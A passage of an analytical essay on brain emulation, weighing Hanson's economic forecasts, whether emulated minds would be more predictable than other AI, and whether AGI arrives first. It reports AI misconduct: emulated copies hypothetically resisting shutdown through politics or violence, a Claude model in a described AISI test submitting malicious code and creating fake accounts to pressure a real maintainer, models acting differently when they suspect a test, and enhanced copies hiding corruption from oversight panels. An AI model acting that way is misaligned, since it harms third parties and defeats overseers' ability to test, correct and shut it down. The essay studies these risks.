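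Shulman offers some evidence that such people exist. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. He notes that deleting a copy is not quite the same, because its memories since the split are lost and only its relatives live on. But soldiers already risk death for their countries, and a soldier whose relatives could continue her life's work might accept death more readily.

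Hanson had made part of this argument in 1994, and many of the emulations in his book end after a single task. But he still pictures them as individuals who belong to a clan and have lovers, careers and a hope of retirement. In Shulman's version, the group's aims come first, so economists might do better to treat the whole group as one decision-maker, which would change their forecasts. For example, Shulman imagines a war in which retaliation kills 90% of the winning side. Self-interested individuals would do almost anything to avoid this, but such a group might treat the deaths as routine deletion and replace the dead with new copies.

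Superorganisms might also end the competition that created them. Copies with the same stable values could serve as police or treaty inspectors, and their governments could delete them before their loyalties changed. Shulman thought rival states might use joint teams of these inspectors to enforce agreements that are impossible today, and eventually form a single world authority. That authority could limit copying and keep wages as high as it liked, which would make Hanson's assumption of lightly regulated markets false.

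Deleting copies is less advantageous where experience matters. Hanson estimates that short-lived copies cut costs by a factor of two or three but give up the chance to learn from the task. As he told a commenter on Caplan's review, workers in many jobs keep learning about customers, tools and suppliers. A superorganism might therefore dominate bookkeeping but have little advantage in running a hospital ward, where staff need to remember yesterday's patients.

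### Which forecasts depend on human nature?

One can test each forecast by asking whether it would survive if the workers were Caplan's docile slaves or members of Shulman's superorganisms.

| Forecast | What it mainly rests on | With docile or self-sacrificing workers |
|---|---|---|
| An hour of work costs little more than the hardware | Cheap copying and competition | Holds |
| Talent no longer earns much extra pay | Cheap copying and competition | Holds |
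| Few humans can live on wages | Cheaper substitutes for human labour | Holds |
| Fast emulations that confer are close together | The speed of light | Holds |
| Clans govern themselves | Trust between copies, and the law | Owners decide, or the clan acts as one |
| Fast emulations have high status | Respect for wealth and seniority | Mostly loses its meaning |
| Emulations fall in love and keep friends | Human needs remaining useful | Doubtful |

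The reliable forecasts are based on costs, though they still assume that no government or monopoly restricts copying. The most secure forecast is that the price of labour would fall towards the cost of hardware, because this would happen whether workers were free, enslaved or devoted to their clan. Who received the difference between that cost and the value of the work would depend on the law.

The other forecasts hold only if emulations want roughly what people want now. Better economics would do little to improve these forecasts, because they depend mostly on whom companies scan first and what rights the law gives to copies. Nobody will know either of these things until the transition has begun.

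## Would an emulated mind be easier to understand than other advanced AI?

An employer might be able to predict how an emulation it employs would behave, even if nobody can forecast how a whole society of emulations would live. This hope has led some people to see emulation as a safer route to advanced AI than training or programming. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom examined this idea and listed three "putative advantages": people would understand an emulation's abilities better than those of other AI, the emulation would inherit human motives, and the transition to machine intelligence would be slower.

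Bostrom found it plausible that people would understand an emulation's abilities better than those of other advanced AI, because they have long experience of what human minds do well and badly. But people could know what an emulation can do at first without knowing how it will change when engineers try to improve it. He thought an emulation might be more predictable than a generic AI at a similar stage, but was unsure how it would compare with an AI that careful programmers had designed to be understandable. Nobody has built a leading AI system that way. The best systems of 2026 are large neural networks that companies train without specifying how they should work inside, so the comparison with generic AI is still the relevant one.

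Bostrom was more doubtful about an emulation's motives. As Grace puts it in *Superintelligence 27*, her summary for a reading group on his book, copying human motives "might require higher fidelity than making an economically functional agent". Even a perfect copy would be of a human being, who might be selfish or cruel. Bostrom also questioned whether emulation would bring a slower transition, and Grace thought it might bring a faster one.

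### Why a copied person might be familiar

Suppose a hospital runs an emulation of a pharmacist who worked there for twenty years. Her colleagues know that she is careful about doses, careless about paperwork and short-tempered with trainees late in the day. They can also read her old appraisals or ask her husband about her. Over those twenty years she made decisions that mattered, mostly when nobody was testing her. An AI company can test a new model thoroughly before selling it, but the model has no such history.

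People who had never met the pharmacist could still make reasonable guesses about her, because they would recognise what she wanted. Bryan Caplan, who has criticised Hanson on the economics of emulation, thinks human motives change very little. On Econlib, he rejected Hanson's claim that our descendants may seem as strange to us as our ancestors should. He sees "a largely constant human nature" and finds Shakespeare's characters at least as credible as those in modern fiction. This evidence is a little biased, since theatres tend to drop old plays whose characters no longer make sense, but the pharmacist would have much more in common with her colleagues than Hamlet does.

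Ordinary conversation would help too. If she refused to fill a prescription, a doctor could ask why and understand the answer. The hospital could also use promises, warnings and contracts to manage her, as people do with one another. These work because most people care about their reputation and future.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, caution that digital minds may differ from humans in important ways, so current human norms would not always be appropriate for them. For example, if an emulation running at five times human speed were sentenced to ten years in prison, the court would have to decide whether it should serve ten subjective years, which would take two calendar years, or ten calendar years, which it would experience as fifty.

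### Familiar minds can still betray

Understanding somebody means being able to predict what they will do. Con artists' motives are very easy to understand, but we don't trust con artists, because trusting somebody means expecting that they won't do harm.

In 2008, while arguing with Hanson, Shulman described a case in which emulations would be dangerous because they were so human. Millions of copies of a programmer called Alice live on one of Google's server farms. A new programming language has just replaced the one they specialize in, and copies of another programmer, Bob, already know it and will work for less. The Alices can no longer pay for their hardware, and they know Google is about to shut them down. Shulman asked whether they would go peacefully or use politics, violence and anything else available to stay alive. Most readers can guess the answer from what they would do themselves.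 He concluded that the owners of capital would probably lose it unless they could control what emulations wanted or force them to obey.

Observers can disagree even about how human beings would behave, though these are the minds people supposedly understand best. Shulman argued that a leading power with emulations would have little selfish reason to treat other people well once their labour was worth less than it cost to feed them. Hanson read this as a claim that such a power would want to kill everyone else, called Shulman's comments "crazy paranoid rants", and asked whether any social scientist found them remotely plausible. The economist James Miller answered that he did.

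Experts can also be badly wrong about how ordinary people will behave in unusual settings. In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. Psychiatrists predicted that about one person in a thousand would continue to the highest level, but nearly two-thirds did. An emulation's circumstances could be much stranger than a psychology laboratory. Bostrom hoped that developers would copy people of exceptional virtue, but he thought it hard to predict how anyone would act once engineers had made them far more intelligent and given them a chance to dominate the world.

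One commenter on *Superintelligence 27* suggested copying elephants instead, because they are clever but do not hunt or make war. Another replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year.

### Would a useful copy keep its motives?

An AI company can make a model more capable without making it safer. This might not be possible with emulation, because a copy accurate enough to do a person's job might also have that person's conscience. If so, developers would get human motives without having to work on them separately, and those in a hurry would be less able to neglect them.

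Whether an emulated mind would be easier to understand depends on what employers check. David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) describes emulation as simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce "approximate patterns of behavior". That is enough for his argument about whether human-level AI is possible, and it would be enough for many jobs. A firm can check an emulated bookkeeper's arithmetic in an afternoon. But her honesty may matter only once in ten years, when she finds an unguarded account, and a copy could match the original bookkeeper in everything anyone had measured and still act differently in that situation. In real brains, character can change separately from skill. Damage to the front of the brain sometimes makes patients reckless or indifferent to others while leaving their intelligence scores almost unchanged.

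In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, Bostrom predicted that emulation would produce "a distorted human-ish mind" before it could preserve somebody's beliefs, desires and personality.

The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition gives a biological reason to expect distortion. The processes that carry signals through the brain from moment to moment seem robust, but those that change it over hours and days are much more sensitive. For example, changing a single amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects how people think, and lost sleep disrupts the proteins that help store memories. The memo therefore compares an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules to the original person on long-term medication, with "altered learning, emotional regulation, and personality". Larger errors might push the emulation into states that no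 living brain can enter, and experience with people would not help us understand those states.

Such an emulation would be most convincing on its first day. The emulated pharmacist's memories and habits would come from the scan, so her husband might talk to her for an hour and notice nothing wrong. The errors would appear as she learned. To find out how much her character changed over ten subjective years, a developer would have to run her for two calendar years at five times human speed. At the estimated $4,000 to $16,000 per subjective hour, this would cost between $350 million and $1.4 billion.

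### Lives that no human has lived

Even an accurate copy could become hard to predict if it lived very differently from its original. A 40-year-old's emulation, running at five times human speed, would reach a subjective age of 120 in sixteen years. If hardware ever allowed a thousand times human speed, it would reach that age in 29 days. Psychologists have never studied anyone with 120 years of memories in a brain that hasn't aged.

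High speed would also isolate an emulation from humans. At a thousand times human speed, it would experience a human colleague's one-minute delay in answering a question as a wait of nearly seventeen hours. Companions running at the same speed would solve most of this. People lived in small bands for most of their history, so a few dozen companions might be enough. But if they were all copies of one person, they would share blind spots, and nobody would be there to tell them if their reasoning had become odd.

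In his 2008 exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky wrote that emulations belong to the "modified-human family" and have its usual disadvantages, including resentment of exploitation, and smart, apparently nice people "all slowly going insane in the same way". He gave no evidence or mechanism, so the remark is only a warning that this could happen. The words "in the same way" matter most, because people in an ordinary workforce break down for different reasons and at different times. If each of a hundred unrelated workers has a 5% chance of breaking down in a given year, about five will, and the others can cover for them. If the workers are instead copies of one person in the same conditions, and any breakdown has a cause they all share, there is a 5% chance each year that all hundred break down at once, and otherwise none do.

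Hanson expected firms to choose people partly for how sane they stayed as emulations. This selection would help if signs of instability appeared early. An owner could also get some warning by running one copy faster than the rest. After a year at five times human speed, that copy would have lived four subjective years longer than copies running at human speed. If it started to go mad in its third subjective year, the owner would have time to change the other copies' conditions or restore them from an earlier save. The warning would be less reliable if the fast copy went mad from its own loneliness.

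Deliberate editing would change emulations more directly. Bostrom, like Scott Alexander, imagined developers using the digital equivalent of psychiatric drugs, which could reach every part of the brain. But a commenter on *Superintelligence 22* worried that such edits could inadvertently change parts of the mind that evolution had never needed to make robust. Brains can cope with ageing and some internal bleeding because animals have always had to, but animals never had to cope with an engineer adjusting one type of synapse throughout the brain.

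Developers could even edit brains without understanding them. They could make random changes to thousands of copies, keep the copies that scored best on a mathematics test, and repeat the process. Most changes would do harm, so this would create many damaged people. The copies they kept would be good at mathematics, but nobody would have selected them for kindness. This selection would add to the evolution of values that Hanson expected cheap copying to cause across the whole population.

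Bostrom proposed a safeguard in which developers would first give an enhancement to a few copies of an emulation, and a panel of unenhanced copies would study the effects. If the panel found that the enhancement had corrupted the recipients, those recipients would get no further enhancements and no part in important decisions. Panel members would remember being the same person as the recipients, so they would be well placed to notice a change of character, but much less able to detect one that a recipient had become clever enough to hide.

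### How predictable is AI in 2026?

Other advanced AI can be surprising even when its developers have tried hard to make it predictable. On 28 July 2026, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test of hacking skills. AISI's *Incident Report* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action" by AI agents against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

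The test was partly at fault. It gave the agents open access to the internet with some safety filters off. Cyber Daily reports that a mistake had left the tasks without an apparent solution, which pushed the agents towards more creative and transgressive methods. The testers also hadn't thought it clearly necessary to tell the models not to manipulate people, given the models' alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as their developers intend. They might have made the same assumption about a human tester, though firms that hire people to attack their systems usually put the permitted targets in writing.

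In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, for which researchers replayed the scenario. When they told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, it attacked just as often. Yet when they asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful, so its stated judgement was a poor guide to its conduct. People also do things they say are wrong, but the pharmacist's colleagues would have twenty years of her conduct to go by, not just what she said.

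The incident also suggests that alignment training may not carry over reliably to unusual situations. Emulation has an advantage here because twenty years of work, friendship and family life have already shaped the pharmacist's character, and an accurate scan would copy all of it at once. Nobody would have to train her to be honest in one situation after another. But her character was formed in human situations, and developers could not assume it would carry over to life as one of a thousand copies, just as they cannot assume Claude's training will carry over to unusual situations.

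Language models learned to write from human text, so they can apologise, joke and explain their reasons like people, whatever is happening inside them. If an emulation talked like its original, that would therefore be only weak evidence that it was accurate. Suppose 95% of accurate emulations could hold a normal conversation for an hour, and so could 80% of emulations with faulty learning rules. If the two kinds were equally common, a normal conversation would raise the chance that an emulation was accurate from 50% to just 54%. Even a confirmed childhood memory that appeared in no record would show only that the emulation was more than an imitation, since a copy with faulty learning rules might have the memory too.

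### Testing a copy

The memo argues that the safety case for emulation is weak. It says an emulation would probably not be more trustworthy than other AI, because developers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a brain, and will have put far more effort into designing and testing the model. Predictable thinking would be easier to build than to copy from a brain. To learn about human values, researchers can interview living people or study language models trained on an enormous amount of human writing. The memo also says an emulation is unlikely to be a good starting point for superhuman intelligence. If small chemical changes can alter a personality, making somebody much more intelligent would probably alter it more, in ways that might be harder to interpret than changes to an artificial system.

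The point about unusual circumstances and small chemical changes is strong. The claim that developers could easily build something more predictable is weaker, because companies have been trying for years and the incident at AISI shows that they still can't do it reliably. The advantage in visibility may also be smaller than it seems. An emulation is software, so its developers could record the activity of every simulated neuron, though they would have much more to examine. The memo estimates that a leading AI model runs on 8 to 16 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or at most about 1.3 terabytes, while an emulation would need 3,000 to 5,000 terabytes.

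Developers can save the state of an emulation or another advanced AI, change one detail of its situation and run it again. In 2008, Shulman described how a government might use this to check emulations' loyalty. It would test some copies to destruction, examine their simulated brains, and regularly replace working copies with older saves. Earlier versions would judge whether new skills had changed later versions' values. Hanson doubted that copies would stay united, noting that twins fight.

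Even perfect test results would give limited reassurance. If a copy resists temptation in all n independent trials, the true rate of betrayal could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The table shows how many betrayals that rate would imply if a million copies later each faced one similar temptation.

| One-hour trials without a betrayal | Highest betrayal rate still plausible | Possible betrayals among a million copies | Cost at $4,000 to $16,000 an hour |
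|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | $400,000 to $1.6 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | $40 million to $160 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 | $4 billion to $16 billion |

Cheaper computing would lower the cost of the trials but would not make them independent. Copies restored from the same saved state and put in the same situation will tend to make the same choice, so testing one temptation ten thousand times gives little evidence of how the emulation would respond to any other.

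The trials are also less informative if the subject suspects a test. In AISI's replay, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much their behavior had improved. Restoring an emulation from a save would erase its memory of earlier tests, but it would still remember agreeing to become an emulation, and anyone who had agreed to that would expect tests.

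Bostrom also warned that experiments on emulations would be experiments on people. Ethical rules might slow research on their motives, and engineers could make them dangerously intelligent before anyone knew how to check or adjust what they wanted. Less scrupulous teams might also take the lead. However, he thought people would be more likely to see that an emulation deserved moral consideration than to see this in a mind quite unlike their own, which they might mistreat without noticing.

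Developers can check an emulation by comparing it with the person it came from, which they cannot do with other AI. Suppose the pharmacist answers a long questionnaire twice, a month apart, and gives the same answer 85% of the time. An accurate emulation should match her about that often. If a faulty one would match her only 80% of the time, a hundred questions might well be too few to reveal the fault, since chance alone typically moves the score by about four percentage points. A thousand questions would almost certainly reveal it, because chance would then typically move the score by only a little over one point.

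Under the usual plan, the scan destroys the person's brain. The developers would have to think of all their questions for her beforehand, and they could never observe how she would have changed over the next ten years. Experiments with mice could provide some of the missing evidence. Researchers could emulate twenty mice from an inbred laboratory strain, train them in a simulated maze, and compare their progress over several months with that of twenty living mice from the same strain. If both groups learned and forgot at the same rate, the emulation's learning rules would probably be about right, at least for mice in mazes.

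## What changes if other AI comes first?

If developers spend years checking emulations against living mice, other AI may first take over most of the work they wanted emulations to do. Hanson's forecasts assume instead that cheap copies of human minds appear while most jobs still require a human mind.

### Why Hanson expected emulation first

When the series *The World Transformed* asked Hanson to name the most important change ahead, he chose emulation and called it the likely route to broadly capable AI. He estimated that ordinary AI research would take two to four centuries to get there, and emulation about one century.

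That comparison would fail if a single discovery suddenly made AI good at everything. Hanson gives several reasons to doubt this in a passage from *The Age of Em* that Muehlhauser reproduces. In sixty years of research, the overall design of an AI system had made only a modest difference to its performance, and new designs were becoming rarer. Better algorithms seemed to depend on better hardware. He also repeats his comparison between minds and cities from the 2011 debate. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he adds that most of the value in tools comes from fairly specialised ones, and expects the same of intelligence.

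Hanson was largely right about hardware, since much of the recent progress came from training networks on far more chips. But the same kind of network improved at translation, programming and mathematics together, so a forecast that treated each subfield separately predicted much slower progress than actually occurred.

Early critics mostly questioned whether emulation would arrive soon. The economist Tyler Cowen noted that neuroscientists he knew had never mentioned such a future and that the prices of hundred-year bonds did not reflect it. In *Tyler Says Never Ems*, Hanson replied that casual talk with telephone engineers in 1960 would not have revealed that mobile phones were coming either. The neuroscientist Daniel Levitin thought that if human emulation were close, somebody would already have emulated an ant.

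A reader of the same post argued that employers want expertise and can get it either by scanning an expert or by training a neural network. The reader thought neural networks would probably come first, because training already worked and was useful, while scanning needed a whole new technology. Other readers of Hanson's blog pointed out that planes are not simulated birds. One replied that people used carrier pigeons for thousands of years before anyone built a plane. But pigeons need only food and training to be useful, whereas emulating a brain requires a scanner that nobody has built.

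### What has changed since

In *AI risk, again*, Hanson (2023) responded to people alarmed by ChatGPT. He still expected another great economic transition, but in a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he allowed that it might come through less human kinds of AI as well as through emulations. In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he discussed full human-level AI arriving within 60 to 90 years and a possible pause in innovation lasting several centuries.

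Hanson explained the pause in an interview with Info-Tech Research Group, *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, recorded about ten years after his book came out. He said that three centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of small peasant cultures, and those with harmful customs tended to die out. Today it has a few very large ones, so natural selection has few cultures to act on. He therefore fears that civilisation will decline before it can build emulations. He now says emulation is "not obviously the first kind of AI we're going to get", though he still gives it a substantial chance. He has changed his expected date for emulation much more than his view of whether it will arrive before other AI.

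Other AI has moved ahead of brain emulation. *My AI Opinions*, a 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, observes that in many domains AI has gone from "dumber than a child" to expert level within a few years. Emulation has progressed much more slowly. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the most advanced simulation of a whole animal in 2026 is BAAIWorm, a model roundworm that can move but cannot learn and does not copy any particular worm.

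According to FutureSearch, the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their dates for AGI later during 2025, then earlier again in early 2026 after rapid progress at Anthropic. FutureSearch uses AGI to mean machines that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. If such machines arrive before anyone emulates a human, emulations will have to compete with them as well as with human workers.

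The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect slower effects. They regard AI as a "normal technology", which changes the economy only as fast as people and organisations adapt to it. *What will be left for us to work on?*, a 2026 talk published on their site, argues that this view holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. It adds that even then, no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, though future jobs will be radically different.

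Even on the slower view, emulation is unlikely to come first. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, so other AI would have to stay below human level for another twenty years or more. Slow adoption of AI could still matter, because many people might still have jobs when emulations arrived. But the habits, licences and liability rules that had kept AI out of those jobs would mostly delay emulations too. The exception might be jobs that the law reserves for humans, if a court decided that an emulation counted as human.

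### How soon could emulation follow?

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts AGI within twenty years, probably within five to ten, and therefore almost no overlap with the likely dates for emulation. The memo says basically everyone who has thought about the question believes this, which overlooks Hanson. Bradford Saad once hoped that emulations would help make AI safe, but he now thinks they are very unlikely to arrive before the critical period for AI.

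AGI could bring brain emulation sooner by designing the experiments and tracing the scans, but it could not make living cells grow faster. Physical steps that have to happen in order take up most of the time in the memo's estimate.

| Step | What takes the time | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cell models | Each batch of neurons needs one to three months to mature | 3 to 12 |
| Test them on mice | Researchers scan, run and check at least one emulated mouse | 2 to 4 |
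| Scan a human brain | Chemical preparation alone takes several weeks | 2 to 4 |

The steps add up to between 7 and 20 months. The author puts the most optimistic total at roughly six months and thinks it could easily take more than twelve.

In the first step, researchers would grow neurons from stem cells, stimulate them, stop all activity with chemicals at a chosen moment, and record the molecules inside. Recording destroys the cell, so each neuron provides data from only one moment. If molecular simulations could replace most of this work, two batches might be enough, one to find the rules and one to confirm them. Otherwise they would need three or four. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million measurements would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what is needed, because nobody has tried to learn the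 full rules for even one type of neuron.

The mouse test then shows whether the team recorded the right things. A failure could mean that a microscope was too coarse, the scan missed an important molecule, or a learning rule was wrong. Each new attempt would take weeks or months, so the two to four months allowed here seem too few. To find out whether an emulated mouse remembers a maze as well as a living one after three months, researchers must wait three months for the living one. The author suggests that a cautious team might also test monkeys.

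More money can speed up the last step. A three-month scan would need about 64,000 microscopes, four times as many as a one-year scan. The optimistic total assumes around $10 billion of equipment. A superintelligent AI might invent a better scanner, but the scanner would still have to extract petabytes of detail from deep inside a brain. Light scatters in the tissue, and magnetic scanners are far too coarse. The author doubts that such a scanner is possible, but admits to not having searched hard for alternatives.

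One commenter on the memo calls its conclusions correct and important but does not check the arithmetic. The author notes that an AI model wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed estimates.

The calculation also assumes that somebody wants an emulation enough to start at once. If AGI already did most work cheaply, few investors would spend $10 billion to build a more expensive worker, and the delay might be much longer than the technical minimum.

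AI would keep improving while emulation was still being developed. *My AI Opinions* estimates how long it will take to get from AI that can do 90% of knowledge jobs to AI that is obviously better than the greatest human geniuses in 90% of fields. It gives a 25% chance of less than one year, 50% of less than four and 75% of less than ten. On those odds, if emulation arrived four years after AI reached the first level, there would be about a 50% chance that AI had already reached the second.

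### Would wages fall a second time?

An employer who can choose among several adequate workers pays roughly what the cheapest one costs. Suppose a human bookkeeper costs $50 an hour and an emulation costs $20. If the emulation arrives first, it cuts the price of bookkeeping by more than half. If AI already does the same work for $2, no one hires the emulation and the price stays at $2.

The actual gap looks much wider. According to the memo, a current AI model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents. An emulation would need several hours at about $40,000 an hour, making it roughly a million times more expensive.

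In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a 2019 post that Arjun Panickssery reprints in the collection *Our Future*, Hanson argues that emulations could win work back from software even if they came second. He observes that new technologies largely replace old ones when the job is much the same everywhere. Asphalt replaced gravel on busy roads, but people still walk, wear wool and buy paper books. Mental work is extremely varied, so he expects human minds to keep many jobs long after computers take the majority. Their great weakness is biological hardware that hardly improves. An emulation would run on the same chips as its competitors, and Hanson thinks brain software is much better integrated than anything engineers write. He therefore expects emulations to "take back many of the mental job tasks" that humans had lost.

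In the post, Hanson therefore puts the chance that the book will prove a useful guide at 80%, up from at least 5%, and offers bets at even odds. When a reader asked what had happened in three years to change his estimate so much, he pointed to the argument itself.

The argument is weak because it treats access to the same chips as equal footing. The memo estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 H100 chips, which could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. If the models of 2030 each need a hundred chips, the same hardware would still run 200. An hour of the emulation's work would then have to be worth more than an hour of work from all 200 models. Cheaper chips would not help, because they would lower both costs equally. Only a far more efficient emulation would close the gap, but the author expects even a simplified one to carry over inefficiencies from biology,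 since much of a brain's activity has nothing to do with abstract thought.

Hanson could still be right about part of the economy. Suppose AI does 90% of all tasks well and the rest badly. People who can do the remaining 10% might earn more than ever, because they are still scarce and everything they work with has become cheap. An emulation of one of them could then be worth its cost, and copies would bring down their high wages. This seems most likely in open-ended work where answers are hard to check, such as running a company or choosing which research to fund. But AI would have to improve enough to make emulation possible and then stop just short of doing such work itself, which the memo's author thinks unlikely.

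### Who would still want one?

Some people would want to be emulated to avoid dying. In *How To Not Die (Soon)* (2020), also in *Our Future*, Hanson explains that an artificial brain could last as long as its owner could pay for replacement parts. People who expect to die before the technology exists could have their brains frozen and wait. He calculates that if a life is worth $5 million, a $50,000 freezing is worth buying at a 1% chance of success. If life in a strange future is worth only a fifth as much, the chance has to be 5%.

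Very few people have accepted this reasoning. Companies have offered freezing for over six decades, but only about 3,000 people have signed up and about 300 have been frozen. Demand would probably grow if customers could talk to someone who had survived the procedure.

In Hanson's original scenario, an emulation works to pay for its hardware. If AI did the same work for much less money, an emulation made for the sake of survival could not earn enough to cover that cost and would have to live on savings. At $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, running one for a week would cost $3.4 million to $13 million. However, it could stay switched off until running it became cheaper. Storing its 3 to 5 petabytes on purchased equipment would cost about $30,000 to $250,000 at the prices the memo assumes. The number of emulations would then depend on people's wealth and how they chose to spend it, and would have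 almost no effect on wages.

Other buyers might want the judgement of a person they trust. A family firm might keep an emulation of its founder to settle disputes, or a government might want several copies of a respected judge to watch over its AI systems. At $40,000 an hour, ten hours of advice would cost $400,000, which is little for a decision involving billions. According to the memo, this market would probably not be large. A living expert with AI tools costs far less, and an emulation's advice is worth having only if the copy is accurate enough to share the original's judgement. The best customers would be those who wanted advice from someone who had died, but that person would need to have been scanned or preserved in time.

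### If emulations came first after all

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom pointed out that a world of emulations might still face a second transition, to AI that was not copied from a brain, and would then have to survive both. If the arrival of other AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and the arrival of emulations carries a 10% risk, emulation first is the safer order only if emulations then cut the risk from AI almost in half, to below about 11%. They might do so, since fast and capable emulated researchers could study the problem for longer.

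Some of Hanson's critics thought the second transition would follow within hours, which would make the era of emulations too short to be worth studying. He answered by counting economic doublings instead of years. If AI were three centuries away at today's pace, and the economy doubles every fifteen years, AI would be twenty doublings away. If emulations arrived halfway, ten doublings would remain. An economy of emulations that doubled every month would complete them in ten months. Hanson expects emulations to run fast enough to experience a career of a century or more during each doubling, so they would experience at least ten subjective centuries in those ten months.

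He adjusted the figure in both directions. Even if access to emulated brains doubled the pace of AI research, which he thought unlikely, reaching human-level AI would still take five doublings. But half of the economy's growth might come from making more emulations, without any new ideas, and then it would take twenty doublings.

The critics imagined a million of the best researchers, each running a million times faster than a human. They calculated that AI would then advance a hundred billion times faster and finish three centuries of work in a tenth of a second. Hanson replied that progress seems to rise only with about the square root of the number of researchers. This weakens the critics' argument less than it appears to, because the square root of a hundred billion is about 316,000, and at that rate three centuries of work would still take only eight hours.

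His reply about cost is stronger. A million emulations at a million times human speed would cost as much as a trillion at human speed. Growing from a billion to a trillion takes ten doublings, even if the whole economy then did nothing but AI research. So a substantial era of emulations would have to come first.

However, an emulation would have to run 1,200 times faster than a human to experience a century in a month. At five times human speed, which is about the most that today's chips allow, it would experience just over four years in ten months. Either way, humans would experience two economic revolutions in less than two years. The count of doublings also starts from an estimate of the time until human-level AI that now looks far too long. If AI were only two years from human level at today's pace, an economy that doubled every month would make that progress in about four days.

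### What would restore the original order?

Emulation could still come first if governments stopped the development of other AI for long enough. The memo describes a global moratorium as the best case for investing in emulation. But the author estimates only a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety at all, and a 10% chance that world politics would then allow a moratorium, for a combined 1%.

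Hanson's economic scenario needs a particular kind of ban on AGI, whether or not emulations make anyone safer. If governments acted only after AGI existed, AI could help researchers build an emulation in a year or two. But unless the ban also covered AI's use, AI would already be doing people's jobs, and wages would have fallen before the first emulation ran. If governments acted before AGI existed, people would keep more of their jobs, but researchers would have to develop emulation without AGI's help, and the ban would have to last for decades. A ban with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has about a 36% chance of lasting twenty years.

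Such a ban could also stop emulation by accident. The easiest way to prevent anyone from training powerful AI is to limit large collections of advanced chips, and an emulation needs thousands of those chips. To allow emulation, governments would have to let emulation laboratories use hardware that is denied to everyone else, and trust the laboratories not to train ordinary AI on it.

According to the memo, spending on the scale of the hundreds of billions of dollars that now go into AI would also bring emulation meaningfully closer, but the author thinks investment that large is unlikely before AGI arrives. A long decline of civilisation, which Hanson now fears, would delay both technologies. It would favour emulation only if people regained the ability to scan and model brains before they regained the ability to train AI, and today AI is far ahead.
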